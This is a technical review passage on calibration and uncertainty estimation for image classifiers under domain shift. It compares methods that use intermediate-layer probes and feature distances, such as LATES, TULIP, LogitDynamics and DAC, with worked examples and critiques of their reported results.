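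On CIFAR-10, Perturb-and-Correct did slightly better than five separately trained networks, which reached 91.10% and 94.63%. On ImageNet it did worse than the Mahalanobis score. Quint's analysis suggests this is because the perturbations mainly affect directions in which familiar images vary a lot, whereas the new classes stand out in directions of low variance. Refitting still helped, since the same perturbed copies reached only 72.53% and 84.40% without it, which is worse than using the original network's confidence.

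There is less evidence on calibration. On ordinary ImageNet images, 20 copies lowered the ECE from 9.1% to 5.4% and the NLL from 0.848 to 0.805, while accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.8%. Quint also fitted a temperature to the copies, which may account for part of the improvement. Quint doesn't report ECE for image classifiers under shift, only how well they detect new classes.

The tests of predictions under shift used 11 robot simulations, in which networks learned from expert movements and then predicted the effects of random ones. Perturb-and-Correct had the lowest NLL on the random movements in eight of them. For a simulated humanoid, however, its AUROC for telling random from expert movements was 0.84 in the main comparison but 0.34 in a separate study, where the copies were usually less uncertain about the random movements than the expert ones.

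### Assumptions, layers and storage

| Method | Layers used | Main assumption | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | One or several | All classes spread around their means in the same way | Class means and a matrix per layer, about 25 MB for the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
| KCal | Penultimate | New inputs follow the same distribution as the calibration set | Up to 32 numbers per calibration example, or 128 for ImageNet |
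| ProCal | Penultimate | Confidence and proximity predict errors as they do on the validation set | Validation features, 229 MB in an ImageNet test |
| *Query2Uncertainty* | Last decoder layer | The link between density and errors continues under shift | Flows with 2.1 million parameters |
| Perturb-and-Correct | One block for images, two layers for robots | A shift breaks relations between activations that hold in training | About 510 MB for a vision transformer and 20 copies |

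All five methods need little storage, but their time per input varies. A vision transformer takes 5.60 milliseconds per image on its own, 5.70 with ProCal's binned version, and 6.29 with its density version. Perturb-and-Correct adds little time if it perturbs only the last block, because the copies share all earlier computation. With 20 copies, Quint's vision transformer processed 98 images per second instead of 100. Perturbing an earlier layer means recomputing everything after it for every copy.

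Most of these methods use a single late layer, so they may miss differences that earlier layers have already discarded. In Quint's robot simulations, perturbing two layers instead of one raised the average AUROC from 0.764 to 0.799 for mild shifts and from 0.904 to 0.922 for the largest ones.

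## Classifiers attached to intermediate blocks

A probe is a small linear classifier trained on the features of one block while the network stays fixed. It outputs logits for the same classes as the network, so it shows which class the features point to, whereas distances and densities measure only how unusual the features are. Comparing probes at several blocks shows whether the evidence for the predicted class appears early, appears only at the end, or keeps changing. Some methods use this information to correct the network's confidence, and others use it only to flag doubtful predictions.

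Earlier layers can be more reliable than the last one under domain shift. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) attached probes to the layers of fixed networks and compared the best earlier layer with the penultimate one. When the probes learned from labelled shifted images, using the earlier layer raised the accuracy of residual networks by 6.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 1.6 on CIFAR-100-C and 16.8 on CMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and digit changes. For vision transformers, the differences were only 1.3, −0.2 and 1.1 points. Earlier layers sometimes also helped when the probes learned only from in-domain images, for example by 7 points on CMNIST. But Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled shifted images, which someone correcting a network in advance does not have.

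### Adding up the logits of several blocks

Layer-stack temperature scaling (LATES), which Khalifa and colleagues introduced, combines the blocks using in-domain data only. It has four steps:

1. Engineers attach a probe to each of d − 1 intermediate blocks.
2. They train these probes on the network's original training data.
3. They run held-out labelled examples through the network and collect the logits of every probe. The network's own final logits count as the d-th probe.
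4. They learn one weight per probe by minimising the NLL on the held-out examples. No weight may fall below zero. The search starts from the uncorrected network, with a weight of 1 for the final logits and 0 for the rest.

If z⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the logits of probe k and β_k for its weight, the corrected probabilities are

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k\,z^{(k)}\Bigr)$$

If β_d is the only weight above zero, this is ordinary temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/β_d. Each weight applies to all the logits of a probe, so there are few parameters to fit. Khalifa and colleagues' experiments had at most 20, far fewer than a full matrix correction requires.

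Suppose a network distinguishes cats, dogs and frogs, and LATES uses one early probe and the final logits, each with a weight of 0.5. For one picture, the final logits are 4, 2 and 0, which become 2, 1 and 0 after weighting. The result depends on what the early probe adds to these values.

| Early probe's logits | Weighted sum | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | Cat | 0.84 |
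| 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | Cat | 0.67 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2, 1.5, 0 | Cat | 0.57 |
| 0, 4, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | Dog | 0.71 |

When the early probe slightly favours "dog", the confidence in "cat" drops to 0.57. The network's lead for "cat" is 2, or 1 after weighting, so the prediction changes to "dog" only if the probe's lead for "dog" is above 2. Neither temperature scaling nor DAC can change the prediction.

The example also suggests how LATES could lower confidence under shift. On clean images the early probe often supports the prediction, as in the first row. If blur weakens the early evidence until the probe's logits are equal, confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.67 even though the final logits are unchanged. But if blur makes several probes favour the same wrong class, adding their logits raises confidence.

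LATES does not measure distance from the training data. In a ReLU network, its weighted sum of probe logits is still linear within each region in Hein and colleagues' theorem, so its confidence will normally approach 1 as an input moves far from that data.

### What the proposition covers

Temperature scaling is one of the solutions LATES can choose. With unlimited held-out data, LATES would therefore never have a higher in-domain NLL than temperature scaling. With limited data, the extra weights could overfit. Khalifa and colleagues prove a proposition for two-class problems that bounds this risk. In words, if the held-out set is large enough, it is unlikely that temperature scaling, or any other choice of weights, would beat LATES by more than a small margin ε in expected loss on new inputs. With n held-out examples and a suitable penalty on large weights, the probability that this happens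 is at most

$$\frac{\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2+2\rho^2}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}$$

where β* stands for the best possible weights and ρ limits how quickly the loss can change with the weights.

The bound is loose. If ‖β*‖ and ρ are both 1, it takes 360,000 held-out examples to bring the probability down to 5% for a margin of 0.1. More importantly, the new inputs must come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so the proposition does not apply under domain shift. It also concerns the loss that LATES minimises, such as the NLL, rather than the ECE. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether LATES helps on shifted images.

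### Calibration and accuracy with LATES

Khalifa and colleagues tested VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Depending on the network, they used between 8 and 17 probes, including the final logits. They trained the networks and probes on 90% of the standard training data and fitted the weights on the other 10%. The table gives the results for clean ImageNet images, with the Brier score's missing constant restored.

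| Correction | ECE | NLL | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.060 | 1.156 | 0.371 | 0.738 |
| LATES | 0.023 | 1.039 | 0.356 | 0.745 |

Both proper scores improved along with the ECE. However, temperature scaling's ECE of 0.060 on clean images is high, roughly three to four times what Hekler and colleagues measured for ConvNeXt and the ViT. Part of LATES's advantage may therefore come from a weak baseline.

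On corrupted images, LATES did better than temperature scaling overall on all three datasets, with the largest advantage at high severity. One exception was accuracy on ImageNet, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Khalifa and colleagues emphasise the improvement in AUROC, but their AUROC probably measures how well the probabilities separate the classes, not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They report 0.991 on clean ImageNet images for a network with 74% accuracy, which would be implausibly high if AUROC measured the latter.

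On CIFAR-100, the difference in ECE is significant under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p < 10⁻⁹), which compares the two methods pair by pair, but not under an analysis of variance (p = 0.148). The Wilcoxon test treated every combination of corruption, severity, network and training run as a separate pair. Many of these pairs share the same trained network, so they are not independent, and the Wilcoxon p-value overstates the evidence. The improvements in NLL and Brier score are significant under both tests on all three datasets.

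The benefit tended to be larger with less training data. Khalifa and colleagues also combined LATES with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions made with random activations switched off. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a dropout rate of 0.2, LATES cut the ECE from 0.019 to 0.0045 and the NLL from 0.151 to 0.144. On CIFAR-100 it cut the ECE from 0.035 to 0.016, but the NLL rose from 0.709 to 0.716 and accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.4%, so the lower ECE does not mean the probabilities were better overall.

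LATES adds less than 0.7% to the computation per image for a ResNet-50, and the probes add at most 1% to the number of parameters. Training the probes takes up to about a quarter of the network's own training time on average.

Khalifa and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, though the same probes could be attached to a vision transformer. Uselis and Oh found small gains for vision transformers, which is a reason to expect less from LATES there, but they measured accuracy, not calibration.

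### Measuring uncertainty at each block

*Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) introduces TULIP, which keeps the network's prediction and uses classifiers at intermediate blocks only to estimate its uncertainty. TULIP usually trains these classifiers together with the network, but they can also be added to one that is already trained.

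Each classifier ends in an approximate Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on how similar an input is to the training examples and becomes less certain as the input gets farther from all of them. An exact Gaussian process would require comparing every pair of training examples, so TULIP uses an approximation from SNGP, an earlier method that puts a Gaussian process at the end of a network and constrains the other layers to preserve distances between inputs.

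For K classes, TULIP turns the logits g₁, …, g_K of each classifier into an uncertainty score:

$$u(x)=\frac{K}{K+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{g_k(x)}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give an uncertainty u of about 0.05, and three logits of 0 give 0.5. The sum in the denominator is the exponential of the energy score, so u falls as the energy score rises. TULIP then takes a weighted average of the classifiers' uncertainties. If an early classifier has an uncertainty of 0.5 and a weight of 1, and a later one has an uncertainty of 0.05 and a weight of 3, the average is 0.16.

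Fitting these weights requires no labels. Benkert and colleagues run held-out in-domain images through the network and count how often the predicted class switches from one classifier to the next. They mark images with many switches as uncertain, fit a logistic regression to predict this mark from the individual scores, and use its coefficients as the weights. This helps when labels are expensive, but switches don't reliably indicate error, since the classifiers may all agree on a wrong class or switch several times before the network reaches the right one.

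#### The condition for preserving distances

TULIP is partly a response to methods that prevent feature collapse by forcing the network to preserve distances. Benkert and colleagues argue that preserving distances can conflict with training, because a classifier has to discard irrelevant differences. In their tests of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, such a constraint raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.4% on the full dataset but lowered it when they made the class sizes very unequal.

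They propose relying on several layers instead, and prove that this can preserve distances on one condition: the first layer must never map two different inputs to the same features. If d is the distance between two inputs and d_l the distance between their features at layer l, there are then weights r_l for which

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L}r_l\,d_l=d$$

The proof uses one pair of inputs, initially a distance d apart. Layer l multiplies the distance between them by a factor ρ_l, so the distance after layer l is d·ρ₀·ρ₁⋯ρ_l. If ρ₀ is not zero, giving the first layer a weight of 1/ρ₀ and all other layers a weight of zero recovers d exactly.

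But these factors differ from pair to pair. Suppose the inputs in each of two pairs are 2 units apart, the first layer reduces these distances to 1 and 0.5, and the next layer reduces both to zero. Recovering the original distance takes a first-layer weight of 2 for one pair and 4 for the other, so no single set of weights works for both. The proposition shows that early layers can retain differences that later ones discard, but not that one fixed combination recovers them for every input. TULIP averages uncertainty scores, not distances. Benkert and colleagues do not enforce the condition on the first layer because they found it unnecessary in practice.

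#### Results for TULIP

The main tests measured how well TULIP separates clean test images from corrupted images or images of new classes. The table gives the AUROC in percent for a ResNet-50.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.5 | 92.7 | 68.0 | 85.9 |
| SNGP | 72.1 | 97.6 | 70.7 | 90.0 |
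| Five networks | 72.5 | 94.3 | 68.0 | 85.7 |
| TULIP | 73.8 | 94.6 | 73.8 | 95.5 |

TULIP beat five separately trained networks in all four comparisons, using one network with about 1.5 times the usual storage. It lost to SNGP only when the CIFAR-10 network was tested on the house numbers in SVHN. Using equal weights instead of fitted ones lowered that network's AUROC on SVHN from 94.6% to 84.0%, and removing the Gaussian process lowered it to 81.1%. Training the extra classifiers jointly changed the ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.5% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.6% to 78.4% on CIFAR-100.

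A high AUROC in the corruption tests means that TULIP can detect damaged images, but not necessarily mistakes, since the network may still classify a slightly damaged image correctly. Benkert and colleagues tested error detection more directly on CT scans of 11 organs. They trained a ResNet-50 on scans from one viewing direction, added test scans from another direction, and measured how well uncertainty separated right from wrong predictions. TULIP's AUROC was 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's across all six pairs of directions. In two of the six, another method that also uses intermediate classifiers did slightly better than TULIP.

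Adding TULIP's classifiers to already trained ImageNet networks also improved detection of ImageNet-C images, raising the AUROC from 86.7% to 88.5% for a ResNet-101 and from 82.2% to 85.1% for a vision transformer.

Benkert and colleagues' evidence on calibration is unusable because it is unclear what their values measure. They list an "ECE" of 1.138 for the uncorrected ImageNet network and 0.678 for TULIP, but an ordinary ECE cannot exceed 1. These values therefore cannot be compared with the ECE of LATES or DAC.

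### How class scores change over the last layers

TULIP learns its weights from disagreements between blocks. *LogitDynamics* (Beigelman and Freiman, 2026) uses labelled examples to learn which patterns of class scores accompany mistakes. It works with ViT-Large, a vision transformer, and keeps the model's weights fixed.

One method first trains a linear probe at each layer to predict the correct class. For a new image, it takes the logit of the network's predicted class from the probe at each of the last L layers, together with the K highest logits among the other classes. It takes the same K + 1 numbers from the network's final logits, which gives (L + 1)(K + 1) numbers. It also adds seven measures of how stable the leading classes are from layer to layer. A linear classifier uses all these numbers to predict whether the network's answer is wrong.

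Three of the stability measures use only the class with the highest logit at each layer. The switch rate is the share of steps at which this class changes. The mode frequency is the share of layers at which the most common leading class is ahead. The commitment depth measures how late the final class takes the lead for good, from 0 for the first layer considered to 1 for the last. With four layers and the final logits, they might look like this:

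| Leading class at each point | Switch rate | Mode frequency | Commitment depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cat, cat, cat, cat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog, dog, cat, cat, cat | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| dog, cat, frog, dog, cat | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The network answers "cat" in all three cases, possibly with the same confidence. Beigelman and Freiman expect more mistakes when the leading class keeps changing. The other measures are the variety of leading classes and the overlap between the top K classes at neighbouring layers.

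The evaluation uses AUCPR with the network's mistakes as the positive cases, so the chance level equals the error rate. Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The "hidden-state probe" in the table predicts mistakes directly from the activations of an intermediate layer.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
| Entropy of the final probabilities | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
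| Lead of the highest final logit | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Classifier on the top K final logits | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.324 | 0.106 | 0.495 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

The fairest comparison is with the classifier that uses only the top K final logits, since it also learns from labelled mistakes. Adding the earlier layers raised the AUCPR from 0.610 to 0.646 on ImageNet, but the final logits alone did very slightly better on Places365. Each test set is only 15% of its dataset, or 1,500 images and about 104 mistakes for CIFAR-100, so the small differences on CIFAR-100 and Places365 are weak evidence either way.

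The Mahalanobis score did poorly on all three datasets, even though it is good at detecting new classes. This makes sense if most in-domain mistakes occur on familiar-looking images that could belong to either of two classes. The hidden-state probe uses all of a layer's features but still did worse than the final logits, perhaps because it has to learn weights for many features from few mistakes.

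Beigelman and Freiman also trained each error predictor on one dataset and tested it on the others. The hidden-state probe lost much more of its accuracy than LogitDynamics did. A direction in feature space that is associated with mistakes on scenes may not be associated with mistakes on objects, whereas a narrow lead for the top class suggests a possible mistake on both. On average, the seven stability measures lowered the AUCPR by 0.011 when training and test data came from the same dataset and raised it by 0.016 when they came from different datasets, so these measures may be most useful where conditions change. But this test changes the classes as well as the images, so it is harsher than domain shift in that respect and provides little evidence about shifts such as fog or a new scanner.

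### Comparing an input's path with the usual path of its class

Probes reduce each layer's features to class scores. In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) instead use the sequence of feature vectors across layers, which they call a trajectory. They average the training feature vectors of each class at every layer to get the class's mean trajectory. For a new image, they choose the class whose mean is nearest at the final layer and subtract that class's mean trajectory from the image's trajectory. The difference at layer l, r_l, is the image's deviation from the class mean.

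A small neural network then predicts the next deviation from the current one. The surprise score adds up the squared prediction errors over all layers l and features j, each divided by its usual size σ² on in-domain data:

$$D(x)=\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\frac{\bigl(r_{l+1,j}-\hat r_{l+1,j}\bigr)^2}{\sigma_{l,j}^2}$$

Suppose the predicted deviation for one feature is 0.5 and σ² is 0.04. An actual deviation of 0.7 adds 1 to the score, and one of 1.1 adds 9. An image can therefore have a high score even if it ends near a familiar class mean, because its path through the layers was unusual.

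De la Jara and colleagues add this surprise score to a detector that uses only the final layer. They first remove the part of the surprise score that the final-layer score already predicts, then give the rest a fixed weight of 0.3. They tested 38 networks on several datasets, setting the threshold to accept 95% of in-domain images and measuring the share of new-class images that were wrongly accepted. They excluded MNIST, where the detectors were already near their limit, which left 152 comparisons. Adding the surprise score to a Mahalanobis detector on scaled features lowered this share in 131 of them, by 4.3 percentage points on average. The share fell less for new classes that resemble familiar ones (from 42.9% to 40.8%) than for very different ones (from 24.8% to 19.2%).

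Adding random noise in place of the surprise score helped in none of 24 cases, so the gain does not come from simply adding another input. It is less clear how much the path itself matters, as opposed to the extra layers. The average gain shrank to 2.7 points with a detector that already combines several layers. De la Jara and colleagues also found that earlier deviations were easier to predict from later ones than the reverse, and that the score still worked when they put the layers in a different fixed order. They therefore claim only that an image's features at different layers are predictably related, not that their forward order matters.

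#### Probes on the changes between layers

A second method in the same paper classifies images and is closer to LATES. It trains a probe on each update, the difference between the feature vectors before and after a block, and sums the probes' probabilities using non-negative weights. It then mixes this sum with the probabilities of a probe on the final features. On clean images from 12 datasets, the mixture raised accuracy for 71 of 72 combinations of network and dataset, by 4.4 percentage points on average. The largest gains came on tasks that depend on fine details, such as telling car models apart.

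These gains are not comparable with the 0.7 points LATES gained on ImageNet, where the final layer was trained on the task together with the rest of the network. The networks here stayed fixed, and most had been trained on other data, so their final features may lack details that the new task needs. One vision transformer, for instance, classified 39.5% of the cars correctly from its final features and 55.0% with the updates.

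Under shift, the updates improved accuracy in 169 of 180 combinations of network, corruption and severity on CIFAR-100-C. The failures were mainly with added noise and severe changes of contrast. Two further tests used images in a visual style, such as sketches, that was left out of training. To separate the effect of the updates from the benefit of combining classifiers, De la Jara and colleagues subtracted the gain from combining two probes on the final features. The remaining gain was 3.0 points on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and 0.65 points on Office-Home, which contains household and office objects in four styles. For CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, the remaining gain was about zero on PACS and slightly negative on Office-Home.

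### Probabilities and rankings

The methods differ in what their outputs mean and in what their developers measured.

| Method | Output | Can it change the prediction? | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATES | A probability for each class | Yes | Calibration and accuracy, on clean and corrupted images |
| TULIP | An uncertainty score between 0 and 1 | No | Mainly how well the score separates two groups |
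| LogitDynamics | A score for how likely a mistake is | No | How well the score ranks mistakes |
| Trajectory surprise | A score with no upper limit | No | Detection of new classes |
| Update probes | A probability for each class | Yes | Accuracy |

Only LATES has direct evidence that its outputs work as calibrated probabilities, and its evidence for a lower ECE on CIFAR-100 is mixed. Update probes also output probabilities, but De la Jara and colleagues evaluated them by accuracy. They also point out that confidence is better suited than trajectories to finding a network's own mistakes, because an unusual trajectory indicates an unusual input, not necessarily an error.

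A score that only ranks inputs is still useful when a system may decline to answer. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such systems with one that ranks perfectly. If a network is right on 80% of inputs, a perfect ranking would let it answer those 80% without a mistake. If it had to answer 90%, its accuracy on them could be at most 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. In tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but barely moved the network closer to this limit, while averaging five networks did better on both measures. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that closing the gap requires methods that reorder the predictions, for instance by using hidden features. LogitDynamics's ImageNet result is consistent with this, since a predictor that finds mistakes better than confidence does must use information that confidence lacks.

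To convert LogitDynamics scores into probabilities of error, one can group validation examples by score, measure the share of mistakes in each group, and fit a rising curve to the results. If the curve has no flat parts, the ranking of examples stays the same. But like a fixed temperature, the curve is fitted to validation data and can be wrong under shift even if the ranking stays good. The converted scores therefore need their own calibration test on shifted data.

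## Which layers to use and how to weight them

DAC and LATES both combine several layers with learned weights, so engineers have to decide which layers to include and which data to use to set the weights. Choosing the data is harder, because in-domain data can show which layers help predict the network's current mistakes but may not show how each layer will respond to a new camera or hospital.

### The layers DAC uses

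Tomani and colleagues use the last layer of each block or, in networks without blocks, each layer where the grid of activations shrinks. They also use the layer just before the first block, the penultimate layer and the logits. They choose these layers to cover several levels of abstraction, from edges and textures to whole objects, without searching for neighbours at every layer.

| Network | Layers | Number |
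|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ResNet-152, ResNeXt-WSL | Before the first block, 4 blocks, logits | 6 |
| VGG-16 | 5 max-pooling layers, logits | 6 |
| DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169 | Before the first block, 3 blocks, penultimate, logits | 6 |
| Xception | Before the first block, 12 blocks, penultimate, logits | 15 |
| ViT-B | Before the first block, 24 blocks, penultimate, logits | 27 |
| BiT-M | Before the first block, 34 blocks, penultimate, logits | 37 |

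The penultimate layer has no separate entry for the ResNets because it is the averaged output of their last block.

In this table, "block" means a group of residual blocks for ResNet-152 but a single residual block for BiT-M. ResNet-152 has 50 residual blocks in four groups, 36 of them in the third group, and DAC uses only the output of each group. BiT-M is also a residual network, with 101 layers, and DAC uses every residual block. (A network of this design has 33 of them, so one of the 34 entries is unexplained.) As a result, DAC fits seven numbers for ResNet-152, including the constant w_0, and 38 for BiT-M.

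The 24 blocks for ViT-B are also puzzling, because *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard ViT-Base with 12 transformer blocks. The 24 entries therefore cannot all be whole blocks. DAC may use two points in each block, one after attention and one after the small network that processes each token. Anyone reproducing the ViT-B results would need to confirm this in DAC's published code.

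More layers did not reliably bring larger gains. With temperature scaling, DAC lowered the mean ECE by 39% for BiT-M with 37 layers, by almost nothing for Xception with 15, and by 44% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with six. These networks differ in many other ways, so changing the layers within one network is a fairer test.

### Removing and adding layers

Tomani and colleagues ran this test by giving DAC different sets of layers and averaging the ECE over clean and corrupted images. They combined each version with other corrections and charted the results.

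1. With no layers, only the constant w_0 remains, and DAC is the same as temperature scaling.
2. With only the logits layer, the temperature depends on how far an input's logits are from those of the training examples. This already lowered the ECE compared with the other corrections alone.
3. With the selected layers from the table, the ECE was much lower again.
4. With all layers, the ECE improved further in some cases but not in others.

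The second result means that part of DAC's benefit does not require hidden layers. The logits-only version is also weaker than it could be, because DAC scales every vector to length 1. The logits (4, 2, 0) and (8, 4, 0) become the same vector, so the temperature cannot depend on the overall size of the logits, which the energy score uses. Adding hidden layers might therefore improve less on a better logits-only method.

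Tomani and colleagues suspect that using all layers causes overfitting, since every extra layer adds a weight. Neighbouring layers also often contain nearly the same information, so the extra weights add little, and the validation data can hardly determine how to divide the total weight among similar layers.

### What the learned weights mean

DAC gave most of the weight to a few layers, and the logits layer was never one of them. The logits still matter because DAC computes the confidence from them. Together, the weights and the ablation suggest that distances in hidden layers provide most of the information in logit distances, plus information that logit distances lack.

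A layer's influence depends on how much its distances vary as well as on its weight, so the weights alone are a poor way to compare layers. Suppose one layer has a weight of 2 and its neighbour distances range from 0.3 to 0.4 on the validation images, while another has a weight of 1 and distances from 0.2 to 0.8. The first layer changes the temperature by at most 0.2, and the second by up to 0.6. Multiplying each weight by the spread of the distances at that layer gives a better comparison.

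LATES has learned weights too, but they apply to the logits of probes. Khalifa and colleagues define a layer's contribution as its share of the total weight:

$$c_k=\frac{\beta_k}{\sum_i\beta_i}$$

They plotted these contributions for a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100. Intermediate layers contributed in both networks, although the last layer had the highest validation accuracy and the fit started with all the weight on that layer. A layer can therefore be worth including even if its own predictions are less accurate than the last layer's.

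The contributions also depend on the scale of each probe's logits. Suppose one probe outputs the logits 6, 3 and 0 and has a weight of 0.2, while another outputs 2, 1 and 0 and has a weight of 0.6. Both add 1.2, 0.6 and 0 to the total, but their contributions are 25% and 75%. An overconfident network has large final logits, so LATES may give them a small weight just to reduce that overconfidence.

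The best layers for DAC may not be the best for LATES. DAC needs layers where unusual inputs end up far from the training data, while LATES needs layers that provide extra evidence about the class, and a layer can do well at one of these and badly at the other.

### Why in-domain data cannot settle the weights

Two layers can look equally useful on validation images but respond differently to a shift. The earlier one-layer example had logits of 2 and 0, with an accuracy of 80% at a distance of 0.3 and 70% at 0.6. These values gave a constant of 0.52 and a layer weight of 3.06.

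Suppose DAC now uses two layers, A and B, and every validation image has the same distance at both. DAC can put the whole weight of 3.06 on A, all of it on B, or split it between them in any way. These choices all give the same confidence on every validation image, so no amount of such data can distinguish between them.

After deployment, some images are blurred, which raises the distance at A to 0.9 and lowers accuracy to 65%. Others have a new background colour, which raises the distance at B to 0.9 but does not affect accuracy.

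| Images | Distance at A | Distance at B | Accuracy | Confidence, weight on A | Confidence, equal split | Confidence, weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| New background | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

With all the weight on A, confidence is right in both cases. With all of it on B, confidence is 15 percentage points too high on blurred images and 15 points too low on images with the new background. An equal split limits the error to 10 points. If blur had affected B and the background had affected A, putting the weight on B would have been right.

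Distances at neighbouring layers can be very similar on validation data, so small random differences may decide which layer gets the weight. Weights that cannot be negative also tend to end up at exactly zero when layers are similar. The way DAC fits its weights may therefore partly explain why it concentrates on a few layers, and a layer with zero weight could still be useful under a shift.

A layer can also become useful only after a shift. If all validation photographs are sharp and free of noise, distances at a layer that responds to noise may vary little and be unrelated to the network's mistakes. The validation data then provide no basis for DAC to give this layer any weight, even though it might provide the best warning when a sensor starts to fail.

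This may also explain why larger validation sets improved DAC's calibration on clean images but worsened it on heavily corrupted ones. Tomani and colleagues call this overfitting to in-domain data, but random errors in the weights are unlikely to be the cause, because they should shrink as the set grows. More data probably let DAC fit the in-domain relation between distance and accuracy more closely, and that relation changed under heavy corruption.

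Smaller validation sets may also have helped by accident. Weights cannot fall below zero, so random errors can only raise the weight of a layer that should have none. This makes the temperature more sensitive to distance, which could help when images are heavily damaged. But the same errors make calibration worse on clean images, so this would not justify discarding validation data.

### Earlier layers under shift

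Choosing a layer by its in-domain accuracy can also lead to the wrong choice. Uselis and Oh trained probes on the coloured digits of CMNIST. The last layer was the most accurate on in-domain images, so an engineer with only those images for testing would have chosen it. On shifted images, the best layer was the sixth in a ResNet-18 and the seventh in a vision transformer, whether the probes were trained on in-domain or shifted images.

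The largest differences appeared when the share of each group in the data changed. Waterbirds, for example, contains photographs of birds whose backgrounds are a misleading clue to their type, while CelebA and MultiCelebA contain photographs of celebrities. Uselis and Oh measured accuracy on whichever group the classifier handled worst. All the probes in this table were trained on in-domain images.

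| Data | Network | Probe on the penultimate layer | Probe on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | ResNet-18 | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The gains were smaller for other shifts. They were 2 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the network, and about 3 points for a ResNet-18 and 1 point for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100-C. For ImageNet networks, the average gain was about 2 points on silhouettes and on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It was 0.91 points on ImageNet-A and 0.34 on ImageNet-R, which contains ImageNet classes in other styles. In these ImageNet tests, Uselis and Oh used the test images themselves to choose the best layer. This produces a small gain even if all the layers are equally good, so 0.34 points is weak evidence.

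No single depth was best on every dataset. The seventh of eight layers reached 86.7% on Waterbirds, close to the best result, while the fifth layer reached 80.6% on CelebA. A few labelled examples from the shifted domain can make the choice easier. When Uselis and Oh trained the probes on at most 3% of the available shifted examples, using an earlier layer instead of the penultimate one raised worst-group accuracy by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA.

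#### Stable features and useful distances

Uselis and Oh suggest that earlier layers do better because their features change less under shift. To test this, they compared the average squared distance D between test and training images with the average among the training images themselves, within the same group:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\left|1-\frac{D(\text{training},\text{test})}{D(\text{training},\text{training})}\right|$$

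Suppose training images have an average squared distance of 10 from each other. If their average squared distance from the test images is 10.5, the sensitivity is 0.05. If that distance is 15, the sensitivity is 0.5. In CelebA and MultiCelebA, the penultimate layer was much more sensitive than earlier layers for groups with few training examples. Uselis and Oh found similar results for damaged images.

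This measure compares training and test images from the same group, so for small groups it may reflect memorisation rather than a change in the images. If the penultimate layer has memorised the few training examples, it would also place new examples further away.

If a layer's features hardly change under a shift, a probe trained on them with clean images can keep working on the shifted images. But the neighbour distance at that layer will hardly change either, so it gives DAC little sign of the shift. The best layer for a probe may therefore be one of the worst for detecting the shift, and engineers cannot use Uselis and Oh's accuracy results to choose where DAC should measure distances.

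### Inside a transformer block

Even after choosing a transformer block, one can read its features at several points. Odonnat and colleagues tested eight points in every block of a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They kept the network fixed and trained linear probes on 11 image datasets, including five versions of CIFAR-10, each with a different kind of severe corruption. The features came from the class token, an extra token that the network uses to summarise the whole image.

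Four of the points are in the small network that processes each token. It normalises the token's 768 numbers, expands them to 3,072, applies an activation function, and reduces the result back to 768. The block's output, the usual place to attach a probe, is the sum of this result and the token before normalisation. The table gives the accuracy in percent for each point at its best depth.

| Data | Block output | After normalising | After widening | After the activation | After narrowing |
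|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.62 | 96.62 | 96.44 | 91.64 | 95.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.07 | 92.20 | 92.28 | 85.30 | 89.98 |
| CIFAR-10, changed contrast | 77.95 | 79.05 | 78.15 | 80.20 | 70.85 |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.75 | 67.75 | 66.80 | 71.15 | 60.90 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.80 | 59.95 | 59.90 | 63.35 | 58.00 |
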